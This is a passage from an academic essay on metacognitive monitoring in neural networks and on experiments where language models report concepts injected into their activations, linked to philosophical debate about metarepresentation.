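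They say that none of the networks is conscious. The theory behind the networks, the radical plasticity thesis, holds that experience occurs if and only if a system has learned about its own representations of the world. The 2007 paper adds that the system must have done this learning by itself and must care about what happens to it, which ruled out every artificial system of the time. *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, still requires the system to care. On this view, the second layer conveys the system's attitude toward a piece of knowledge, such as belief, hope or fear. Lau's monitor has the narrower job of determining whether a percept reflects the world now.

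### Recent descendants

In *MAPS*, Vargas Mazuera, Kastel and colleagues (2025), including Pasquali and Cleeremans, brought back the comparator and let activation build up gradually in both networks. On clear patterns in the blindsight task, 86% of wagers were good. Accuracy on the main task rose from 95% to 97%, but gradual activation gave the same gain without the second network.

The group then tried the design on simple video games, where individual moves have no right answer. The second network instead learned to predict whether the latest reward was above a moving average of recent rewards. This is a judgment about how the game is going, so an agent that saw an approaching enemy clearly but lost to it would get a low wager. The effect on play was mixed. Over three runs of each version, the average validation score rose from 0.48 to 1.65 in one game and fell from 24.6 to 21.6 in another.

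Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built an agent that moves around a small grid, sees a degraded cue, and reports which of two cues it was. A module called the self-model reads 89 numbers from inside the agent, including its memory state, the contents of a shared workspace and the action it is about to take. Phua trained the module to predict whether the agent's report would be right. With the self-model in place, accuracy was 88.5% and the type-2 AUROC was 0.92. When Phua replaced the module's output with zeros, accuracy barely changed, to 88.2%, but the type-2 AUROC fell to exactly 0.50.

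Phua compares this to blindsight. However, the agent's confidence output received input only from the self-model, so when that input was all zeros, the output had to stay nearly constant, at about 0.54. The result confirms that the wiring works as intended, but it doesn't show that good confidence estimates require a self-model. The damaged agent still computed probabilities for its actions, and those might have predicted its errors quite well.

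Another of Phua's experiments comes closer to the problem a reality monitor faces, because Phua injected random noise directly into the workspace and the disturbance therefore arose inside the agent. Agents of this design tolerated the noise whether or not the self-model was switched on. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show whether confidence would have fallen on the disturbed runs.

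### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues introduced ConfidNet in 2019. It is a small network that takes a trained classifier's features as input and estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

Suppose a classifier is shown a cat and gives "dog" 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "horse" 0.1. Its softmax confidence is 0.7, although its answer is wrong. The true-class probability is 0.2. A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a right answer, since no other label can be higher. With K labels, a value below 1/K guarantees a wrong answer, since some other label must be above 1/K. For values in between, the answer may be right or wrong.

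Nobody can compute this number for a new image, because that would require knowing the label. On the training images the labels are known, so engineers can train the second network c to predict it from the features z, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(c(z_i)-p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)^2$$

where y_i is the correct label of image x_i. The output that minimises squared error is an average. For features z, it is

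$$c^*(z)=\sum_k \Pr(y=k\mid z)\,p_k$$

This formula shows when a second network can help. If the classifier's probabilities are correct given its features, then Pr(y = k | z) equals p_k and the best output is the sum of the squared probabilities, which anyone could calculate from the softmax alone. ConfidNet can help when the classifier's probabilities are wrong for a recognisable kind of case. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 for one kind of picture, but half of those pictures show cats. The best output is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is a useful warning.

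ConfidNet needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to learn from, and a modern classifier may make very few on its own training images. This may partly explain why ConfidNet did not consistently beat softmax confidence in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison. Like the Mahalanobis score, ConfidNet would miss noise that gave an image of a cat the features of a typical dog.

### Networks that read outputs

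Some systems that their designers call metacognitive don't read hidden states. *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation* (Gummadi, Kent and colleagues, 2023) describes a second network that works alongside a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, building and so on. The second network takes as input a map of the predicted labels and a map of each prediction's entropy. It doesn't receive the original image or the first network's hidden states.

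The second network was trained to predict which pixels the first network had labelled wrongly, and its output was then used to find unfamiliar objects. The maps let it take context into account. For example, high entropy is normal where grass meets a bush but suspicious where grass meets a building. The segmentation network was also fine-tuned to be uncertain about objects that had been blurred beyond recognition.

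The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve on two test sets. This measure summarises what share of the flagged pixels are unfamiliar as the threshold varies, and higher is better.

| Method | Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Extra layers in the segmentation network | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Second network | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning on blurred objects | 0.64 | 0.61 |
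| Fine-tuning and second network | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning. On Fishyscapes Static, adding the second network to the fine-tuned one raised the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged from 15% to 35%, measured at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels.

Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio (2021), in *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss*, studied a classifier in which each block of layers passes on its result after a delay, so the output starts as a rough guess and settles over several steps. They trained a second network, MetaCog, to read the sequence of outputs and tell CIFAR-10 photographs from images in three other collections. MetaCog did better with the whole sequence than with the final output alone.

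The speed of settling seems to reflect mainly how typical an image is. Quick settling had a rank correlation of 0.49 with a measure of how well an image fits the regularities of its dataset, but only 0.14 with how consistently people label it. This suits MetaCog's task, because typicality is close to what a novelty detector needs.

### MetaGen

Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, designed MetaGen, a system that learns, without being given any correct answers, which errors its object detector tends to make. MetaGen is a probabilistic model, not a second neural network. Its only input is the detector's lists of objects for several views of a scene, and it assumes that every view contains the same objects.

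For each category c, MetaGen estimates a miss rate M_c and a false-alarm rate FA_c. The probability that the detector reports the object in a given view is

$$\Pr(\text{report } c)=\begin{cases}1-M_c & \text{if the object is present}\\ FA_c & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

MetaGen infers these rates and the contents of the scenes together. Suppose that, in three views of one scene, the detector reports a cone every time, a cylinder twice and a sphere once. The most likely explanation is that the cone and the cylinder are there, the detector missed the cylinder once, and the sphere was a false alarm. MetaGen then raises its estimate of the false-alarm rate for spheres, which affects how it interprets the next scene.

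Accounting for a detector's learned error rates can reverse the result of a majority vote. For example, a detector that misses 10% of spheres and reports a sphere in half of the views without one might report a sphere in three of five views of a scene. The probability of that particular pattern is 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.007 if a sphere is present and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 if it isn't. If half of all scenes contain a sphere, the probability that this one does is 0.19.

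Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors, each processing 75 scenes. MetaGen identified the scenes' contents with 85.6% accuracy when it looked back over them using its final estimates. A majority vote over the views reached 80.3%, and a version of MetaGen that never updated its error rates reached 80.7%, so the benefit came from learning about the detector. MetaGen's lead over the majority vote was largest at a fairly high level of noise, where MetaGen reached 58.9% accuracy and the vote reached 19.2%.

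The simulated detectors made their errors independently in each view, as MetaGen assumes, but real detectors often repeat an error across views. A detector that mistakes a shadow for a dog may do so from every angle, and MetaGen would then infer that a dog is there.

Of all these systems, MetaGen comes closest to explicitly classifying a percept as a hallucination, and it can do this for a particular report, but only with several views. With a single view, the score for a reported sphere depends only on the error rates and on which other objects the detector reported, so a real sphere and a hallucinated one in the same surroundings would get the same score.

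### One monitor for each layer

Butlin and colleagues sketch a design made specifically for perceptual reality monitoring. A first-order network processes sensory data and top-down signals through a series of layers. A separate second-order network for each layer reads that layer's activations and outputs the probability that its representation is true to the world. In 2023, they knew of no attempt to implement the theory.

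The architecture is simple, but it is hard to provide the second-order networks with a training signal for which states were veridical. Butlin and colleagues suggest several ways to provide one.

If the errors come from random internal noise, engineers can run the first network many times on the same input, average its hidden states, and label any state far from the average "unreliable". They can then train the second network on these labels. After training, the second network can judge a single run, whereas a measure of spread always needs many runs. But averaging can't remove an error that an expectation causes on every run.

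Comparing the senses can supply training examples. For instance, a bark with no dog in sight can be labeled as a doubtful sound. The label may be wrong, because the dog may be behind a fence, and the method doesn't work for a shadow, which can't be heard or felt.

A system can move and check whether a percept changes as it should. When a camera turns left, a real object shifts right in the picture, but an unchanging internal image produced by a fault stays in place. This test provides a label for errors that repeat on every run, unless they also change correctly with movement.

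A second network can learn, without labels, to predict upcoming first-order states from past ones and treat large errors as a sign of unreality. A falling ball is easier to predict than a hallucination caused by random noise. Deliberate imagery is also predictable, so Butlin and colleagues suggest using the degree of effortful control as a further signal. A network trained this way also seems likely to reject some real events that are hard to predict, such as a bird suddenly hitting a window.

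They also consider training the second network as a model of the world that estimates how probable a percept is. They point out that sufficiently coherent imagery would then get the "real" tag and become conscious. That would explain why people experience mental images at all, but it fits badly with Michel's account, in which the monitor's main function is to prevent such signals from being mistaken for perception.

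Even with perfect labels, a monitor that reads only one layer cannot always distinguish real activity from noise. Suppose that a pattern in a layer comes from a real dog 95 times out of 100 and from noise the other five. A network that reads only that layer can do no better than output 0.95 every time the pattern appears, which is the same ratio that the best discriminator in a GAN computes. If noise produced the dog pattern in a late layer, the earlier layers might still contain cat features. A monitor that read both layers could detect the mismatch, but in this design each monitor reads one layer, so the early monitor would score the cat features as real and the late monitor would score the dog pattern as real.

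### The training target decides what the network monitors

The systems differ more in what they learn to predict than in how they look on a diagram.

| System | What it reads | What it learns to predict or infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cleeremans and colleagues, digits | Hidden units | Whether the answer is right |
| Pasquali and colleagues, blindsight and grammar | Differences between input and output | Whether the answer is right |
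| Pasquali and colleagues, gambling | Hidden units | Whether the card wins |
| *MAPS*, video games | Differences between input and output | Whether reward is above its recent average |
| Phua | Memory, workspace and intended action | Whether the coming report is right |
| ConfidNet | Features | The probability given to the true label |
| Gummadi and colleagues | Predicted labels and their entropy | Which pixels have wrong labels |
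| Iuzzolino and colleagues | Outputs over time | Whether the image is from a familiar collection |
| Berke and colleagues | Lists of reported objects | Which objects are present, and the detector's error rates |
| Butlin and colleagues, proposed | The activations of each layer | Whether that layer's state is veridical |

MetaCog is a separate network that observes a first one, but it learned to recognise familiar images, so it is another novelty detector. It would still be one if its input were replaced with the first network's hidden states.

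A second network trained on a classifier's features can learn to detect different things depending on its training labels. If the labels record whether each image was familiar, the network will tend to flag a clearly seen pangolin and accept dog features produced by noise. If they record whether the classifier's answer was right, it will probably do the same, because the classifier has no label for pangolins and dog features usually go with right answers. Engineers could instead inject noise into the hidden layers on half of the runs and label each run as disturbed or undisturbed. The network would then have no reason to flag an animal just because it is unfamiliar, and it could learn whatever traces the noise leaves. These labels require no manual annotation, since the engineers know which runs they disturbed. The network might still miss kinds of disturbance that were absent from its training.

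### Is it only a few more layers?

A sceptic can point out that the two networks together form one larger network. Every layer of an ordinary classifier reads the hidden state of the layer before it. If reading a hidden state were enough for metarepresentation, any deep network would contain many metarepresentations, and calling its last few layers a monitor would add no information.

The objection is right that where one network ends and the next begins is a matter of convention, and a single network with two outputs could do the same work. But the two outputs are correct under different conditions. Suppose engineers retrain a classifier badly, so that it calls every husky a wolf. The right label for a photograph of a husky is still "husky", but the right verdict on the classifier's answer has changed from "reliable" to "unreliable". An ordinary layer helps produce a label, whose correctness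 depends only on the picture, whereas the correctness of a monitor's verdict also depends on the first network.

This doesn't settle whether a second network's output is about the first network's state, since the second network could still meet its target by learning which pictures are hard. It does explain why extra layers alone are no substitute. Gummadi and colleagues enlarged their segmentation network until it had as many parameters as the original network and its monitor combined, and trained it on the street scenes in the usual way. The enlarged network was worse at finding unfamiliar objects than the original network with its separate monitor, slightly so on Lost and Found and much more so on Fishyscapes Static. The extra layers had never learned to predict errors, so the comparison is evidence for training a network to predict errors, but not for keeping the two networks separate.

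Keeping the second network separate has practical advantages. Gummadi and colleagues' second network needs only labels and entropies, so engineers can add it to an existing segmentation network without access to that network's hidden layers. It adds about 6 milliseconds to a computation that takes 25. Pasquali and colleagues could freeze their second network and use it on a new task because its weights were separate from those that had to change.

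## Language models that report changes made to their own activations

A second network that reads hidden states may only be learning which inputs are hard, so a better test is to change a hidden state while keeping the input the same. Researchers have now done this with large language models, which can also answer questions about the change. Because the text is the same with or without the change, a detector of unusual inputs can't distinguish the two cases. If the model's answers still vary with the change, they must depend on the state itself.

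These experiments add no second network. The same model does the first-order work and produces the report on it.

### Concept injection

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to put a chosen concept into a model's activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the residual stream after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over other words. Concept injection adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream h at one layer:

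$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The strength α controls how hard this pushes the model towards bread.

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

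In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, a strong injection of "dust" made it claim that a faint speck of dust was present, which is the kind of mistake a reality monitor should prevent.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
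- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the network. A model that works out its state by rereading its own answers doesn't qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state internally before or while reporting it.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because someone has made it more likely to say "love". Lindsey does not claim to show metacognitive representation directly, but offers indirect evidence. Making a model more likely to say "bread" doesn't by itself explain why it answers "yes" when asked about injected thoughts.

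It could do so if injections made "yes" more likely in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found this in the small model Llama-3.1-8B, where injections favoured "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no general increase.

In another experiment, which is closer to reality monitoring, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name its "thought" or to copy the sentence. All the Claude models performed well above chance, so they could keep the injected content at least partly separate from the text they were reading.

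### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B, an open model, comes to answer "yes" after an injection. By default, a set of "gate" features promotes the answer "no". An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Different injected concepts activate different carriers, which suppress the same gates.

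The mechanism is more than a single direction that means "yes". Suppose the model said "yes" whenever the injected vector v had a large enough overlap with some fixed direction w:

$$w\cdot v > t$$

Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two concepts in pairs of detectable concepts, and in 23.3% of pairs both the difference and its opposite triggered detection. The threshold test can't account for this. The threshold t can't be negative, because the model answers "no" when v is zero, so if v passes the test, −v has a negative overlap and must fail.

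These reports still work much like an anomaly detector. The signal grows with the size of the disturbance, and the model reports a disturbance when the signal passes a threshold. Training strongly affects that threshold. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in activation space that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

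Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two much larger models. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers at its best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at its best layer for naming. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", a word it also gives 97% probability when simply asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice an anomaly in their thinking and make up an explanation afterwards.

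Some of the detections may be spurious. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it claimed to detect an injected thought more often.

A system that fails to name the concept could still be a reality monitor, because Michel's monitor does not copy the content of the state it judges. It does, however, need to be able to locate that state.

### Finding where the change happened

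Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether a model could tell where a concept had been injected into its activations. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue.

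| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. The results somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials.

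The researchers found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Gate heads influence whether the model reports a position, and router heads help select which one. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different candidate position, that position became the most common answer. The model therefore computes whether to report a position and which one to report in partly separate places, which resembles the verdict and pointer in Michel's reality tag. But the model's verdict is "changed", which is not the same as "internally generated" or "unreliable".

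Locating a change may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences. The model's developers published its weights at every stage of training. Early in training, when the model's answers were still at chance, a linear classifier that read the activations at the end of the prompt found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. By the end of training, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before training, with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%, compared with about 11% for guessing.

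These injections were four times the size of a typical activation. They leave a trace that even an untrained network passes along, so a model could learn to detect it without any broader ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same trace as their classifier.

### Rival explanations

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, then switched the injection off before asking the model about it. Any evidence of the injection therefore had to come from the stored states of earlier tokens.

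With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Activations near the end of the network also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best prompt, this was 1.66 bits out of a maximum of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

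Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compare five accounts of these results:

| Account | How it fares |
|---|---|
| The injection disturbs the model or favours "yes" in general | Answers to questions with a clear "yes" or "no" hardly moved |
| The injection makes the model say words related to the concept | The injection was off, and the answer was a number from a shuffled list |
| The model detects an anomaly without its content | This could explain the "yes", but not the choice among nine concepts |
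| The injected representation persists, and later layers read it to answer | This is enough to explain the results |
| The model represents its first-order state as such | "No result here requires it" |

The last two accounts are easy to confuse because both involve reading a hidden state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model also reads its hidden states when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process separable from first-order processing, and that a model's answers alone can't show it has one. Macar and colleagues' circuit is a step towards the mechanistic evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for, but Singh and colleagues think it could still be a first-order anomaly detector.

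### Random noise

A mechanism for rejecting noise should notice random disturbances at least as readily as meaningful ones, but in several of these experiments the models noticed random ones less readily. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. Zou and colleagues' models scored below the 10% chance level on random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, which is possible because "none" counts as a wrong answer. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concepts.

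Part of the reason may be that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any given direction. In OLMo 3 32B, which has a width of 5,120 dimensions, the typical cosine between the two is 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014, so a random direction would barely affect features that respond to particular concepts.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for more pervasive noise. The researchers disturbed every token of a sentence at every layer, either by adding Gaussian noise or by randomly setting activations to zero. Given two sentences, all eight models could identify the disturbed one at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Given a single sentence, most of the models reported strong Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time, and none had a false alarm rate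 above 12.6%.

Language models can therefore detect noise in their activations when it affects a whole sentence, but they fail to detect a single random change.

However, a model can notice noise without judging whether its states are reliable. As a control, Fornasiere and colleagues asked simple questions about pairs of sentences, such as which one was about animals, while disturbing the model's activations for one of the two. Within the range of strengths they used, every model answered at least 95% correctly. The disturbed states were still a good guide to the text, so there was little reason for a reliability monitor to reject them. Nobody asked the models whether the states were reliable, only whether there had been a disturbance.

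Michel's own example of noise is face-selective neurons firing spontaneously. This is also more like injecting a concept than adding a random vector, because a meaningful representation is active without its usual cause. Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% on injected concepts is therefore more relevant to the theory than its poor performance on random vectors.

### Internal tampering or altered input?

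Singh and colleagues added a "gaslighting" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B passed the original test, reporting many injections and giving few false alarms. But when they could only report an injection or report nothing, they also reported injections in gaslighting trials. When the researchers added "altered text" as a third option, neither model reliably distinguished changes to the prompt from changes to its activations. Llama mostly answered "hidden intervention", while Gemma mostly answered "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularities in general.

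Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is itself introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't merely translate the change into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that altering the text also changes hidden states. A model that confuses altered text with directly altered activations may have access to its states and still be wrong about what caused them.

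The reply seems right about introspection, but accepting it means conceding what matters most for reality monitoring, the ability to sort states by their source. A system that can sense its states but confuses their sources lacks this ability.

Gaslighting is still an imperfect test of that ability, because a reality monitor should classify an implanted image of an elephant the same way as one that a person generates when told to picture an elephant. The more relevant contrast is between an injected concept and the same concept in the text. Zou and colleagues tested this by replacing a candidate token with the concept word itself, without an injection, and the models rarely picked out that position. Together with Lindsey's copying experiment, this result suggests that language models have some ability to separate injected content from what they read.

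### Direct access and inference

A system can judge one of its states by examining the state, or it can infer the state's reliability from other things it knows. Someone who says "I probably misread that sign, because it was dark" is inferring. A language model might report low confidence in a long multiplication because it learned in training that language models are bad at arithmetic. That confidence could be well calibrated even if it did not depend on the states that produced the answer.

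Concept injection excludes this kind of inference because the outside cues are the same on every trial. Other tests of introspection exclude it less reliably. In a test by Ji-An and colleagues, a model receives sentences with labels computed from its own activations and has to predict the label of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the model on one version of this task. In another version, they removed the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

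Training a model to report its internal signals doesn't guarantee that it reads them directly, either. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report signals such as a neuron's activation. The reports matched the signals in normal operation but often didn't reflect the change when the researchers altered a signal directly, because the models had learned to use other signals that usually accompany it. Including such changes in the training fixed most of the problem for neuron activations.

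To test whether a model has direct access to its own reliability, researchers could secretly impair it on some subjects and check whether its confidence falls only on those subjects. Impairing it on every subject would be less informative, because the model could lower its confidence on everything.

Under perceptual reality monitoring theory, a monitor can infer some things from cues such as voluntary control, but it must get evidence such as the signal-to-noise ratio from the state it is judging.

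### When the altered state is visual

Most of these experiments alter states that represent words or ideas, but the theory is about perception. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that take images as well as text. On each trial, the model had to say what it saw, whether it had received an injected thought, and what the thought was.

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly did better than a control that asked it for the first word that came to mind. The table shows Gemma's reports about a blank grey image. Strength is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of the activation it is added to.

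| What the researchers added, and where | Strength | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text concept, while the model answers | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Visual concept, at the image tokens | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Visual concept, inside the vision encoder | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% |
| Random direction, at the image tokens | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |

In the first row, Gemma correctly named the concept as a thought, without also reporting it as seen, in 34.7% of trials. It reported concepts that entered through the visual pathway as objects in the picture. It flagged random disturbances in the same place, but only at a higher strength. Gemma therefore behaves somewhat like the device in the first section that filters out static but accepts every vivid memory as current perception.

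The model was also more likely to report stronger text injections as seen, with the share rising from 0% at a strength of 0.1 to 51% at 0.4. A monitor that treats a strong signal as a sign of reality, as the human monitor may do, would produce this pattern. A more mundane explanation is that a strong injection makes the model write the concept in the first blank on the answer form, which was for the visible object.

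The prompt strongly affected these verdicts. It included a sentence telling the model that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the share of concepts reported as seen rose from 23% to 65%, and correct reports of thoughts fell from 34.7% to 10.0%. A human reality monitor's verdict is supposed to be harder to change, as in the magic show example.

Showing the model a real object reduced correct thought reports to 2.7%. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked the model for ordinary captions of photographs, visual injections led it to mention an absent object in 87% of the captions, compared with none without injections.

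## Whether a single number can represent a perceptual state

A language model can describe its verdict on an injected thought in words, but an anomaly detector produces only a number, such as 0.7 or 16, and nothing in that number determines what it is about.

Suppose a classifier often misclassifies dark, blurred photographs, and such photographs compress into small files. File size then correlates with the reliability of the classifier's states. If engineers send every small file to a person for checking, the system uses that correlation. But file size still doesn't represent the classifier's state as unreliable. To do that, it would need a correctness condition about the state, under which a small file is a mistake whenever the classifier has represented the photograph accurately.

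Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. Pressing on the eye makes cells in the retina fire, and people see spots of light. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists still describe these cells as representing light, not pressure, because only their response to light is part of how vision works.

### Shea's argument about reward prediction errors

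The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a single number can be about another representation. Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, takes his example from models of learning by trial and error. In these models, an animal keeps an estimate V of the reward that each action brings on average. After acting, it compares the reward r with its estimate and corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the difference:

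$$\delta = r - V \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta$$

The difference δ is the reward prediction error. If the estimate for pressing a lever is 4, the reward is 6 and α is 0.1, then δ is 2 and the estimate rises to 4.2. Some midbrain dopamine neurons behave much like δ. In Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys, these neurons fired more than usual after an unexpected reward and less than usual when an expected reward did not arrive.

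Shea counts a signal as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation. An instruction counts if the condition for carrying it out concerns such content. A commentary that shares the paper's title, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), illustrates the test with a price tag. The remark "that's more than I was planning on spending" is a metarepresentation because it is about the tag's content, whereas a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is only about its form.

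We can work out a signal's content by asking what explains the behaviour it guides. Shea holds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. If noise changed δ from 2 to −2, the signal would misrepresent the current estimate for the lever as too high. The estimate would then fall to 3.8, and the animal might give up a good lever.

Shea concludes that δ has two contents: a description of the estimate as differing from the current feedback by a certain amount, and an instruction to revise the estimate in proportion. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* makes a similar argument about perception. In a perceptual hierarchy, a lower level sends a prediction error to a higher level, which then corrects its predictions. The error concerns the content of the earlier prediction, so it too is a metarepresentation.

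If a δ of 2 means that the animal's estimate is 2 too low, the truth of the signal explains why correcting the estimate helps. Suppose the lever delivers 6 units of reward on average, but the animal's estimate is 4. A reward of 6 then produces a δ of 2, and the estimate is indeed 2 too low. A deflationary reading would explain δ without mentioning any representation, and the obvious candidate is that the reward was 2 units better than average. On that reading the signal is false, because the reward was exactly average, even though the animal does well to act on it.

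A δ of 2 also cannot mean that the reward was 6, since a reward of 102 produces the same δ when the estimate is 100. In both cases, the feedback is 2 higher than the estimate.

### The same test for three scores

A softmax value of 0.7 for "dog" represents something about the picture. But engineers often pass only the highest value to a filter, which accepts any label whose value is above a threshold. The filter treats 0.7 for "dog" and 0.7 for "truck" alike, so the number can't represent anything about dogs to the filter.

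A deflationist could say that the number then measures how clear the picture is. This reading has difficulty explaining the error of the badly retrained classifier that calls every husky a wolf. If its confidence is 0.95, the picture may be perfectly clear, and the filter will still let a wrong label through. If 0.95 means that the label is very probably right, the failure can be explained by the fact that this is false for the husky.

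Softmax confidence can therefore become a metarepresentation by Shea's test when a filter uses it this way. This result is limited because the number is about the classifier's label, not the features behind it.

The Mahalanobis score depends only on the features, but that does not make it a better candidate. It measures how far one set of features is from the usual ones, which is a fact about their form. The formula would give the same result if the features represented nothing.

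Perhaps the score acquires a content about reliability because it carries information about errors. But it carries information about other things too. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, explains a proposal by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures a signal's content by how far it moves the probability of each possible state, on a logarithmic scale. Take the perfect novelty detector from the example of 1,000 images, 200 of them novel. A flag raises the probability that the classifier misread the image from 0.13 to 0.25, and the probability that the image is novel from 0.2 to 1:

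$$\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.13}\approx 0.94 \qquad \log_2\frac{1}{0.2}\approx 2.32$$

The detector's flag carries information about both the novelty of an image and the reliability of the system's reading of it, and the calculation behind the flag doesn't settle which of the two it represents. On Shea's approach, that depends on what explains the detector's success. If engineers chose the detector because it was good at finding unfamiliar images, the flag represents novelty. There would be a better case that it represents reliability if they had kept the detector because it caught misread images.

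The candidate that most clearly passes the test is a second network trained to predict whether a classifier's answer is right. An output of 0.2 is a mistake if the answer was right, and whether it was right depends on its content.

A network trained to tell disturbed hidden states from undisturbed ones is a harder case for Shea's test, because whether noise disturbed a state depends on the state's cause, not its content. Michel's two sample verdicts differ in the same way. The truth of "101 reflects the world as it is right now" depends on what the state at 101 represents, unlike the truth of "101 is internally generated". The test therefore doesn't clearly cover this network, which is awkward because the network was trained on the task closest to reality monitoring. But Shea offers the test as a sufficient condition, so a verdict about origin could still count as a metarepresentation for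 some other reason.

### Do such signals only evaluate or regulate?

The philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees that people and some animals monitor their own thinking, but denies that they need metarepresentations to do it. On her view, they rely on feelings, such as certainty, that evaluate a mental activity and guide what to do next. An animal could have these feelings without any idea that it has a mind. Proust calls this procedural metacognition. On a view like this, a reward prediction error regulates learning without being about an estimate.

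Shea's test already allows for regulation, because it covers instructions. To carry out the instruction to raise the estimate, the animal has to change the content of another representation. Proust's side can reply that the real instruction is to strengthen a connection between neurons, which is again a matter of form. Both descriptions fit the same neurons. The description in terms of content seems to me to explain learning better, because strengthening the connection is an improvement only if the estimate was too low.

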